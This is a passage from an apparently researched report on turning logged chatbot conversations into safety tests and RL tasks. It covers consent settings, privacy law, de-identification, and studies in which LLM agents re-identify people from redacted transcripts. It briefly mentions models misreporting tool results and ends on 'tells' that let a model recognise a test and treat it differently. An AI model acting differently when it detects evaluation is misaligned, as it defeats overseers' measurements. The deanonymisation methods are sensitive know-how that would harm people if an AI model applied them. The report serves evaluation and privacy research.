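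Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the error from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, though the difference in the paper was not statistically significant. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the grader no longer had the text in which the model expressed uncertainty.

WildChat may be better suited to ranking models than to estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, the tool for simulated audits, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mostly reflect how often models make ordinary mistakes, so the match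 doesn't show that old chats can reveal rare, serious failures.

### Choosing and refreshing a sampling window

Sampling from a short, recent window reduces lag, but the window can fall in an unusual period. Anthropic (2026) began sampling Claude conversations continuously and found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who sampled only that week would overestimate how common tax requests would be in June. Sampling whole weeks includes weekdays and weekends in their usual proportions, but identifying seasonal changes requires a much longer record.

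A short window also contains fewer conversations. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, which handles billions of messages a day, but a product with 5,000 eligible conversations a day needs 40 days to collect 200,000. One week would give it 35,000, and a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear three or four times.

Regular refreshes keep the logged usage recent, but the developer has to repeat the filtering, de-identification and rebuilding each time. Scores from different refreshes also can't be compared directly. If the old model scored 70% on January's tasks and the new one scores 72% on April's, the new model may be better or the tasks may be easier. The developer has to run both models on at least one common set to find out, so it is useful to keep January's set as far as retention limits allow.

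### Reweighting an old log

If the mix of requests has changed but each kind of request has stayed much the same, a developer can correct the estimate without collecting new conversations. Each logged conversation of kind $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is that kind's share of the log and $q_k$ is its share of current use.

Suppose the developer collected 100,000 conversations when coding made up 20% of use, and coding now makes up 40%. The candidate model misbehaves in 12 of the coding replays and 8 of the others.

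| Kind of request | Logged conversations | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 20,000 | 12 | 40/20 = 2 | 24 |
| Everything else | 80,000 | 8 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 6 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20 | | 30 |

The forecast rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000. It is less precise than a forecast from a new sample of the same size, because 12 coding cases are weighted to count as 24. The standard error is about 24% of the estimate, compared with 18% for a new sample.

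The developer needs to know each category's current share of usage, but an automatic classifier can measure this without anyone reading or keeping the conversations. Outsiders could try published usage figures, although the categories in those figures would have to match those in the log.

Reweighting can't account for kinds of use that are missing from the log. Suppose 10% of current conversations ask the assistant to act on the user's email, a feature that didn't exist when the developer collected the log. The weight would be 0.1 divided by zero, and the log would have no email conversations to apply it to. If the developer ignores email, the forecast stays at 30 per 100,000. If the true rate is 200 per 100,000 for email tasks and 30 for everything else, the overall rate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 200, or 47 per 100,000.

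Reweighting an old log to match current usage helps little when the log has only a few examples of a task. If email made up 10% of current usage but only ten of 100,000 logged conversations, each would need a weight of 1,000, and a single failure would add one percentage point to the forecast failure rate. Reweighting can also mislead when the requests within a category have changed. Doubling the weight of coding requests from 2023 adds more short questions about code, when current users may be handing over whole projects. Likewise, giving more weight to WildChat's few technical chats would not make them representative of agent sessions.

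### Training on last season's requests

Stale training data affects the model itself, whereas a stale test gives a wrong estimate that the developer can correct later. In RL, the algorithm tries to raise the average reward over the training tasks, so common kinds of task have the most influence. For example, one version of a model might solve 10 percentage points more coding tasks than before, while another solves 3 points more of everything else. If coding is 20% of the log, the average gain is 2.0 points for the first version and 2.4 for the second, so training favours the second. If coding has reached 40% of usage by the time of release, users would have gained 4.0 points from the first version and only 1.8 from the second.

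Seegmiller and Preum tested how lag affects training, though with imitation rather than RL. They divided WildChat's roughly 13 months into 12 periods and trained small models to imitate the logged answers. One model trained on prompts up to an earlier period, and the other trained on an equal number of prompts that extended to the test period. GPT-4o then judged both models' answers to prompts from the test period.

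Across 64 such comparisons with three base models, the model with older data lost about 44% of the time and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. It tended to lose more often as the lag grew. The prompts had also clearly drifted. MAUVE measures the similarity between two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Older and newer prompts scored 0.54 on average, while randomly drawn sets scored 0.96.

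This is a modest disadvantage, much smaller than the 73% average loss rate in the paper's abstract. That average also includes models trained on one group of users or one region and tested on another, which lost almost 90% of the time. The effect of time alone is hard to isolate. Both models were trained partly on data from the early months, which would make the difference smaller. But WildChat offered GPT-4 only from October 2023, so the newer data may have contained better answers to imitate.

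RL would remove that last problem, because the model makes its own attempts instead of copying logged answers, but the requests would still be old. A developer can replace some of them during a long run, provided each new task has a working environment and grader, or can retrain frequently on live use, as Cursor does. Using only the newest requests is also risky. A model trained on February's Claude conversations would see relatively little coursework, and might reach users just as students return in the autumn.

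## What consent terms and privacy law allow

A developer that wants fresh logs every month also needs permission to use them. For consumer chats, that permission usually comes from a default setting that the user hasn't changed. Business contracts and privacy law further limit whose conversations can become tests or training tasks.

### Settings for consumer chats

OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Google's equivalent setting, Keep activity, also controls whether Gemini saves a user's chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users who don't want Google to train on their chats have to turn the setting off themselves, as BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* explains. Anthropic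 asks new users to choose when they sign up, but its privacy policy of July 2026, archived by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, allows training "unless you opt out".

Opting out doesn't have the same effect everywhere. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stops using older stored chats in future training runs, though it warns in Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that models already trained, or in training, will still include them. The other terms in the table come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

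| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | In unless the user opts out | In unless the user opts out | In while Keep activity is on |
| Effect of opting out | New chats stay out | New and stored chats stay out of future runs | Future chats stay out |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; up to 30 days' storage | No training | No training; 72 hours' storage |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, unless already de-identified | Gone within 30 days; no future training | Human-reviewed chats remain for up to three years |
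| Business accounts | Out by default | Out by default | Separate terms |

Training opt-outs have exceptions that matter to anyone building tasks. If a user who has opted out clicks "thumbs down" on an answer, OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on the whole conversation, and Google may use the user's last 24 hours of chats. OpenAI may also use content from Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has turned off the main training setting.

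On consumer plans, Claude Code follows the same training setting as Claude's chat app. OpenAI's Codex has a separate switch for training on the environment around a task, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it. In 2025, Cursor did not train on the code of users who had Privacy Mode on, so the live use it learned from came from people who had left it off.

Permission can also cover a request but not the material needed to replay it. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connectors such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat, according to *Is my data used for model training?* If Claude read Keller's workbook through a connector, the developer might have her complaint about cell D14 but not the workbook.

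A stored conversation may not be available for training. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not retain. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this data is stored for safety work because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Business conversations are still excluded from model training by default. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, counted 725,219 records in one company's conversation table but did not check which of them the company had permission to train on. The size of a developer's logs may therefore overstate how much data it can use for training.

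### Anthropic's reversal and the argument over defaults

In March 2024 Anthropic promised not to train on people's chats unless they opted in, reported the material, or triggered a safety review. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) changed that policy. Existing users had until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

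Anthropic presented this as a choice, but the switch in the pop-up was already on, which drew criticism in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's documents aren't consistent about this. Its policy for people who don't use Claude still refers to data from users who have "opted into" training.

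The companies argue that including people by default benefits everyone. OpenAI says that conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic adds that conversations help its safety systems catch harmful content without flagging harmless chats.

Critics mostly don't dispute that the data is useful, but Wheeler notes concerns about user agency, and *Anthropic users face a new choice* describes many users as oblivious to the changing policies. These concerns are hard to answer with usage figures. If 80% of users leave a data-sharing setting on, that group includes people who agree with the company, people who don't care, and people who have never seen the setting.

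### Does opting out of training also prevent testing?

A developer can test a candidate model on Keller's conversation, record the score and delete the conversation. Training on the conversation changes the model, and deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't undo the change. A user might therefore agree to evaluation and refuse training, but the companies' settings don't offer that choice.

In practice, OpenAI has used a single consent choice to cover both evaluation and training. For Deployment Simulation, it analysed ChatGPT traffic only from users who allowed their data to improve its models, and it cited its privacy policy as the reason. Under its offer to business customers, organisations that share their API data likewise agree to its use in "evaluation and training".

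Anthropic's wording leaves more room for testing. Until July 2026, its opt-out covered using conversations to "train our models and improve our Services"; it now covers using them to "train and improve Anthropic AI models". Anthropic also lists a separate purpose, improving services and research "excluding model training", that covers conversations. The opt-out may apply to a test that leads to a fix in the model, since that arguably improves the model. A test that only estimates how often a model lies looks more like research, and users who opted out can't tell from this wording whether Anthropic might run it on their chats.

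Opting out of training may not prevent training for safety purposes. Anthropic may still use an opted-out user's flagged conversations to train its safety models and for safety research. Google still uses chats to protect users and the public when Keep activity is off, and its examples of this include updating safety classifiers, which is a form of training.

Using a log for RL probably poses more privacy risk than using it in a test, but less than training a model to imitate it. RL reinforces the model's own successful answers, so it doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce Keller's message. But a successful answer might repeat a customer's name from her spreadsheet, and training would then make that answer more likely. None of these companies' terms gives users a separate choice about RL.

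### What European law requires of a test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any processing of personal data, including a brief test. The developer needs a lawful basis, and consent is one of several. Consent requires a clear action by the person. The EU's Court of Justice held in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box was not enough, so a company can't treat an unchanged default setting as consent.

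The companies mainly rely on a different basis, legitimate interests. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites this basis for training on users' content, and Google cites it for improving its models. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how the basis applies to AI. A company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data for that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

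A replayed safety test easily passes the first step. Whether it passes the second depends partly on the evidence in earlier sections. If invented prompts predicted misbehaviour as well as real ones, the developer would struggle to show that it needed Keller's conversation. Many simulated tests are unrealistic, which helps the developer's case, but reusing old rates worked well, which weakens it somewhat.

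Data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the personal data it needs, conflicts with the need for large samples to find rare failures. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, cutting the sample from 200,000 replies to 100,000 raises the chance of finding no cases from about 14% to 37%. This is a reason to keep the larger sample, but it doesn't justify keeping customers' names in tests that don't need them, such as a test of whether the model can repair a formula.

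Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, a company must collect data for stated purposes and can't later use it for an incompatible one. Keller, for example, shared her figures to get a total fixed. OpenAI and Google therefore list service improvement among their purposes before they collect data. The Board expressly left the compatibility of purposes out of its opinion, so the opinion doesn't settle whether a developer could turn an older conversation, collected only to provide an answer, into an RL task.

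It also left out the special rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Using such data requires an additional justification, and legitimate interests does not qualify. This omission is serious for chat logs because people often discuss these subjects with assistants.

Where a company relies on legitimate interests, people have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. With an opt-out switch, the user doesn't have to give a reason or wait for a decision. But the right to object covers any processing on this basis, including testing, whatever the company calls its switch.

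### When a trained model still contains personal data

Even after a company deletes a log on schedule, the GDPR may still apply to a model trained on it. The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and that ordinary queries would produce such data. Storing numerical weights instead of text does not automatically make a model anonymous. The assessment has to consider every means of obtaining the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case, and the Board expects companies to document their tests against known attacks.

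If a company trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it. If the model still contains personal data, the original violation can affect its later use, and a regulator could in the most serious cases order the company to delete the model. European law has no separate rule for testing and training, but training creates a liability that a company doesn't have if it only runs a test and then deletes it.

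Two later developments give companies somewhat more room. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, that data with coded identities is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. This could help an outside firm that builds tasks from de-identified logs, provided the firm cannot reasonably work out who the users are. The logs would still be personal data for the AI company if it could trace them back to users. Two months later, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

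California took a similar position on models in a 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy law, under which personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

### Changed promises in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking their own privacy promises. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning for applying a looser privacy policy to data the company had collected under a stricter one. In February 2024 it warned that quietly rewriting terms to permit AI training on existing data could also be illegal.

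Anthropic's 2025 change avoided the most obvious problem because it notified users and did not apply to chats they left untouched. Resumed chats are less clear-cut. If someone adds a line to a conversation from early 2025, the new terms cover the whole conversation, apparently including messages written under the old promise. The user has at least seen the pop-up, but may not realise that adding to a chat can bring months of earlier messages under the new terms.

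The FTC has also treated a trained model as part of the violation. Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, a much greater loss than a test set would have been.

Courts can also force a company to keep data it promised to delete. In 2025 a US court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for a lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, an order that OpenAI's Brad Lightcap called "a sweeping and unnecessary demand". Here too, having to keep a chat as evidence doesn't give the company permission to train on it.

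### How permission changes the sample

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with files, traffic from employees, businesses, and Codex, and everyone who had opted out. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of the "filtered slice" that remained.

The resulting bias is easy to express. Let $e$ be the excluded share of conversations, $r_{\text{in}}$ the rate of misbehaviour in the included ones and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the excluded ones. The rate across all use is

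$$R=(1-e)\,r_{\text{in}}+e\,r_{\text{out}}$$

and the error from measuring only the included conversations is

$$r_{\text{in}}-R=e\,(r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose opted-out users account for 20% of conversations. The model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 included conversations and 50 of every 100,000 excluded ones, perhaps because people who opt out discuss more sensitive problems. The true overall rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 per 100,000. The developer measures only the included conversations and gets 30, so the bias is 0.2 × (30 − 50) = −4 per 100,000.

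A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias. With 200,000 conversations, the standard error is about 3.9 per 100,000, nearly as large as the bias. With two million, it falls to about 1.2, but the estimate still centres on 30, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal the problem either if the developer filters live traffic the same way. In this example, the forecast and the measured live rate would both be 30, while the rate across all users would be 34. The comparisons by Williams and colleagues test how well replay predicts behaviour within their slice, but not whether that slice resembles the rest of the traffic.

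Several of the exclusions probably matter. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and business and Codex users are likely to give a model longer jobs with more tools. Filtering out those conversations removes many of the cases in which a model could misreport a tool's result. The direction of the bias could differ between behaviours, so no single correction factor would work.

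A developer can count the conversations it excludes but can't use them to measure $r_{\text{out}}$. Where the terms allow it, abuse monitoring might provide a partial estimate, at least for harmful content. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats needs particular care because, if opted-out users' chats enter a dataset only when a classifier flags them, those users will look far more troublesome than they are. Simply adding those chats to the sample could turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

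The same formula supports a statistical argument for including users by default. If only 5% of users opted in, and the two rates were still 30 and 50, the overall rate would be 49 and the bias −19. Default inclusion keeps $e$ small, which makes the test more accurate, but users included this way haven't necessarily agreed to take part.

Deletion can also bias a test set over time. If a developer keeps tasks from January for later comparisons and removes each conversation that its user deletes, the set will gradually lose the kinds of conversations people most want to erase. OpenAI can avoid some of this bias because its deletion promise doesn't cover copies it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Keeping those copies helps keep the test set stable, but it also means retaining conversations that users believe are gone.

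### People named in someone else's conversation

Column A of Keller's workbook lists her firm's customers. They have no opt-out setting, and most will never know that an assistant has processed their names. The same is true of a colleague discussed in a draft complaint, or a relative whose symptoms someone describes to a chatbot.

The companies pass much of the responsibility to users. Anthropic makes users responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions for what they submit, and Google asks them to respect other people's rights. Few users would ask every customer for permission before getting help with a calculation that uses customer data, so these terms do more to assign blame than to protect those customers.

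European law gives the customers rights against the company directly. Anthropic's policy for non-users lists rights to access, correct and delete personal data and to object to its use, but warns that these rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out. Before making a request, a customer would have to suspect that their data was there. If the developer has replaced the customer's name with a surrogate, it may be unable to find the right record, even when someone who knows the customer could recognise them from the purchases and dates around the name.

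Keller therefore can't settle how her customers' data is used just by giving her own permission. A developer can reduce the problem by removing the customers' details before anyone builds a task, or by choosing conversations that never contained any. The second option is safer for the customers, but it would exclude much of the office work that people now bring to these assistants.

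## Attacks on de-identified conversations, and what protection costs

A developer can easily replace the names of Keller's customers. It is much harder to stop someone from working out who they are from the rest of the conversation. Suppose Keller's assistant can read her contacts and send email, and she types:

> Send the quote to Priya, not Tom. She took over buying at the island's only rye bakery when he went on sick leave in March. Her number is 555-0142 and they want 3/4 of a pallet.

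The developer wants to hide who Priya and Tom are and still have a task that a model can carry out. The two aims conflict because the task needs some of the details that identify people.

### From masking names to rewriting the message

The simplest method is pattern matching, in which a program looks for text with a fixed form. It finds a phone number such as 555-0142 but not a name such as Priya, because names have no fixed form. Name recognition uses a small model to label words as people or places from their context. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines the two methods. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on 100 invented résumés. Pattern matching, together with the applicant's known name, caught 88.9% of the private details but missed every referee's name. Adding name recognition caught everything and took about 13 milliseconds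 per résumé.

Real conversations are messier than résumés that all share one layout. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) found 159 names left in 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had already cleaned with Presidio. The tool could miss a name typed in lower case, such as "priya".

Once the program has found the private details, it has to replace them. If it uses one label for every name, the request becomes "Send the quote to [NAME], not [NAME]", which nobody can carry out. Numbered placeholders keep the two people apart, as in "Send the quote to [PERSON 1], not [PERSON 2]". But the tools that Yashwant and colleagues tested give a full name and a first name different numbers, so "Priya" in the message would no longer match "Priya Nair" in Keller's contacts.

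With consistent surrogates, the request becomes "Send the quote to Anita, not Mark". The developer keeps a table of replacements and applies it to the message, the contacts and every tool result. The new names must also match the pronouns "she" and "he". If the filter misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones, whereas it would stand out among placeholders.

None of this hides the fact that the customer is the island's only rye bakery, which could identify it. A language model can instead rewrite the whole message: "Please send the quotation to the new buyer, not her predecessor. The customer is a small specialist bakery and wants 3/4 of a pallet." More thoroughly, one model can try to infer personal facts from the text while another keeps rewriting it until those guesses fail. The contact list then needs job titles that match the rewritten message, or the assistant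 won't know who the new buyer is.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Unlike the methods so far, differential privacy offers a guarantee against cleverer attackers, because it limits how much any one record can affect what the developer releases. A developer can train a text generator on many logged messages, limiting each record's influence and adding random noise during training, and release only what the generator writes. The generator might produce "Forward the invoice to the new manager, not the old one", because many people make requests like that.

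Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Let $D$ contain Keller's message and $D'$ be the same data without it. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely her message can make any result. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the result can become at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, which is 1 at $\varepsilon=0$, about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$. $\delta$ is a small extra probability that allows for rare failures of this bound. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows or later finds online.

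The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If each message is a record and Keller sent 50 messages, the bound for all of them together is $50\varepsilon$ (with $\delta=0$), so it is safer to treat everything from one user as a single record. Even then, the generator might learn about Tom's sick leave if many different customers mention it. The guarantee also makes the generated data less useful for safety testing, because a request that only one user ever made can hardly influence the output, and so the data will contain few of the oddest requests.

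Differential privacy can also apply to rewriting a single message. DP-MLM replaces words one at a time with random choices from a language model, and its $\varepsilon$ applies to each word. Keller's message has 36 words, so $\varepsilon=10$ per word adds up to $\varepsilon=360$ for the message, which is formally almost no guarantee. Thareja and colleagues' DP-Fusion runs a model with and without the sensitive words and blends the two sets of next-word probabilities, keeping the result close to the version without them. It protects only words that have been marked as sensitive, so the rye bakery gets no protection if the filter marks only "Priya" and "Tom".

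### Finding people after their names are gone

In 2026, several groups tested whether language-model agents with web search could identify people from the clues that remain after de-identification. Some used interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, which Anthropic had published in December 2025 after redacting some details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search for that work. The agent found the right publication for six of the interviews, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified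 nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and got two wrong. They also identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News from posts with direct identifiers removed, for $1 to $4 each. These users had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most.

The rates are high partly because the researchers picked people who had described traceable work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is closer to the risk for an average participant, but it leaves out anyone whose identity they couldn't confirm.

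*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a developer's own logs. The researchers chose 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave all 30 to an agent together. The agent correctly named one person, from a group of at most 12 possible users. It narrowed the search first by location and affiliation, then by the person's role, research topic and publications, and finally by the dates of events in the chats. One success in such a small group is too little to estimate how often this would happen. It does show how clues build up over a conversation, and an assistant that asks follow-up questions draws out more of them.

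Wen and Li also built a test with known answers by generating 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best agents named 47% to 48% of these people. The researchers then tried several protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attacking set-ups had solved. Without protection, the attackers succeeded 75.1% of the time on average. Masking names with Presidio reduced this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 45.9%. The strongest attacker, Kimi K3, still named 85.3% of the people after masking. A role mentioned together with a project and a period of time often identified the person, much like "took over buying", "rye bakery" and "March". Replacing Priya with Anita would presumably do no better than masking, because the same clues remain.

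Replacing the identifying facts with false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34.2%. Some agents noticed the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. False facts also put other people at risk, because an attacker who believes them may accuse a stranger.

A developer, or anyone else who can read a user's identified history, may be able to link a de-identified conversation back to that user. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that holds users' identified histories and receives new conversations without names. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match. At a setting that wrongly matched up to 10% of unknown users, this linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 coding-agent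 users, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. Numbered placeholders and changes to writing style gave little protection.

An attacker can learn private facts without finding a name. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model inferred users' country and gender fairly accurately from cleaned chat logs, though it did worse on age. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a masking tool removed 99.7% of direct identifiers from court judgments, but a model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal facts. Methods that focus on one person can also leave others less protected. One rewriting set-up protected 47.2% of the facts about the applicant but only 36.2% of those about everyone in the judgment, although the pattern reversed in short online posts. A filter that focuses on Keller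 could likewise leave Tom's sick leave in the text.

### How much useful content survives

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, compared protection with usefulness on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Their own method, AURA, uses a web-searching model to list details that could identify the speaker, masks them, and has a model fill the gaps. It then chooses among several versions, prioritizing privacy. The table shows the range across three attacking models and the share of useful information a judge model could still recover.

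| Protection | People re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier guess-and-rewrite method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA clearly improves on the earlier method, losing less information and protecting more people. The detailed instructions, which specified what to preserve as well as what to change, protected people less than the brief ones. At $\varepsilon=10$ per word, DP-MLM stopped every attack by destroying the text. Its formal guarantee was very weak even at that setting, so a method's formal guarantee can differ greatly from the protection it gives in practice.

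Hiding particular facts involves a similar trade-off. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether a model can edit a text to comply with a policy, such as one that makes employees' health confidential. If an email mentions Tom's sick leave and the size of an order, the model should remove the sick leave and keep the order size. The test covers 514 texts, mostly emails, and 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. When GPT-4.1 chose words to mask, it hid 36.4% of the sensitive facts and kept 82.0% of the others. One full rewrite hid 68.2% and kept 55.1%, and a second pass hid 77.0% and kept 44.4%.

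Losses on this scale can ruin a task. If a task depends on five ordinary facts and each has an independent 55.1% chance of surviving, all five survive only about 5% of the time. With masking, all five survive about 37% of the time. A developer can improve these odds by telling the rewriter which facts the task needs, but has to know them in advance.

Rewriting can also add false details. In GPT-4.1's rewrites, 150 of 4,460 facts (3.36%) had no support in the original. Jeon and colleagues include deliberate name changes in that count, so the rate of real errors is lower. But a single wrong number can break a task. If the rewrite changes 3/4 of a pallet to half and the grader still checks for 3/4, a model that follows the instructions will fail, and RL will train it away from the correct answer.

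A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, hid 64.1% of the sensitive facts when it saw the whole text, but 55.2% when it redacted the text piece by piece. Later passages can reveal that an earlier detail was sensitive, so it is better to redact a finished conversation as a whole than message by message.

Simple filters also remove too much. In the tutoring sessions, Zhou and colleagues judged that 64.87% of the redacted messages had lost content that wasn't private, much of it numbers. They had no access to the originals, so a language model inferred the missing content from context, and people checked a sample of its work. On a repaired version of the data, Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 pieces of text as dates. It could easily turn Keller's order into "[DATE] of a pallet". Presidio found 75% of the private details and Gemini 3 Pro, with a plain prompt, found 76%, but 89% of what Gemini flagged was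 private, compared with 25% for Presidio. Telling Gemini which passages contained mathematics made almost no difference. A language model had helped to write the answer key, which may favour using a language model for detection.

Whether surrogates preserve more than placeholders depends on the use. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which introduces a surrogate-based tool, reports that surrogates kept 94.85% of the meaning by an automatic similarity score, against 81.59% for placeholders. But in *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), placeholders did less harm when a model classified whole sections of text, while surrogates did better when it recognised individual names. *Redakto* (2026) reports no substantial loss from anonymisation in most cases. Keller's request depends on telling two people apart and finding one of them in a contact list, which favours surrogates.

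### When a model trains on what the filter missed

A personal detail that de-identification misses can spread further in training than in a private test, because the model may memorise it and repeat it to other users. The risk is greatest when the model is trained to imitate logs, because each training pass makes the logged words more likely. If a log mentions Tom's sick leave, for example, the model becomes more likely to write "sick leave" after a mention of Tom.

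RL reinforces a personal detail only if it appears in the model's own successful attempts, for instance as "I've sent it to Priya, since Tom is on sick leave". If the sentence is equally common in failed attempts, the reinforcement from successes and the penalty from failures roughly cancel out. The model can also copy the detail from the prompt each time, so memorising it is less useful. Memorisation is still possible despite both of these factors.

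Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which people extracted personal data from trained models with simple prompts. More recently, Wen and Li found that three open models could identify 15% to 28% of the interviewees even without web search. The models had learned about these people, who have a public presence, in earlier training, so these figures don't measure how often a model memorises private messages during fine-tuning or RL. A developer can measure this in its own training run by planting invented details, such as a fake bakery with a fake phone number, in some of the tasks. If the trained model assigns the fake number a higher probability than similar numbers it never saw, it has memorised the number.

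Differentially private training limits memorisation even of details the filter missed, but the added noise usually makes the model learn less well. Surrogates offer partial protection with less harm to learning, since a model that repeats the surrogate "Anita" reveals no real name. Training on surrogates also keeps the model from learning to write placeholders to users. Medical models often train on masked text, and Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, note that researchers had made little effort to understand how this affects the models.

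### Choosing protection for a test, a training task or a public release

For a private test, consistent surrogates are usually the best choice. They leave the task doable, and a language model can find the private details with fewer false alarms than Presidio. People can still be identified from the resulting text, so much of the protection has to come from restricting who can read it, keeping it separate from account histories and deleting it on time. Surrogates might also make the text look like a test, which is a separate problem.

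A training task needs more protection, because the developer can't control what the finished model will repeat. The developer should replace names with surrogates and rewrite the task to remove sensitive facts it doesn't need, such as Tom's sick leave. The developer can then run a known correct solution through the rewritten task. If the grader rejects it, the rewrite has probably damaged the task.

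For a public release, masking names is clearly inadequate. Rewriting the text with a method like AURA reduces the risk, but a developer can't recall the data when attackers improve. On the same 143 unprotected interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. Text from a differentially private generator is the safest option if $\varepsilon$ is small and the guarantee covers everything from one user, but it will contain few rare requests. A developer can let outsiders test models on rare requests by keeping the data private and running the tests for them. Wen and Li plan such a service for their interviews and are not releasing the transcripts, even though a model wrote every answer in them.

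## Signs left by redaction, filtering and paraphrase

When a developer replaces Priya's and Tom's names in Keller's message, the replacements may reveal the edit. A tell is a feature that reveals that a task is a test or that someone has altered it. A model that responds to tells may treat the task differently from a live request.

### How each step can mark a task

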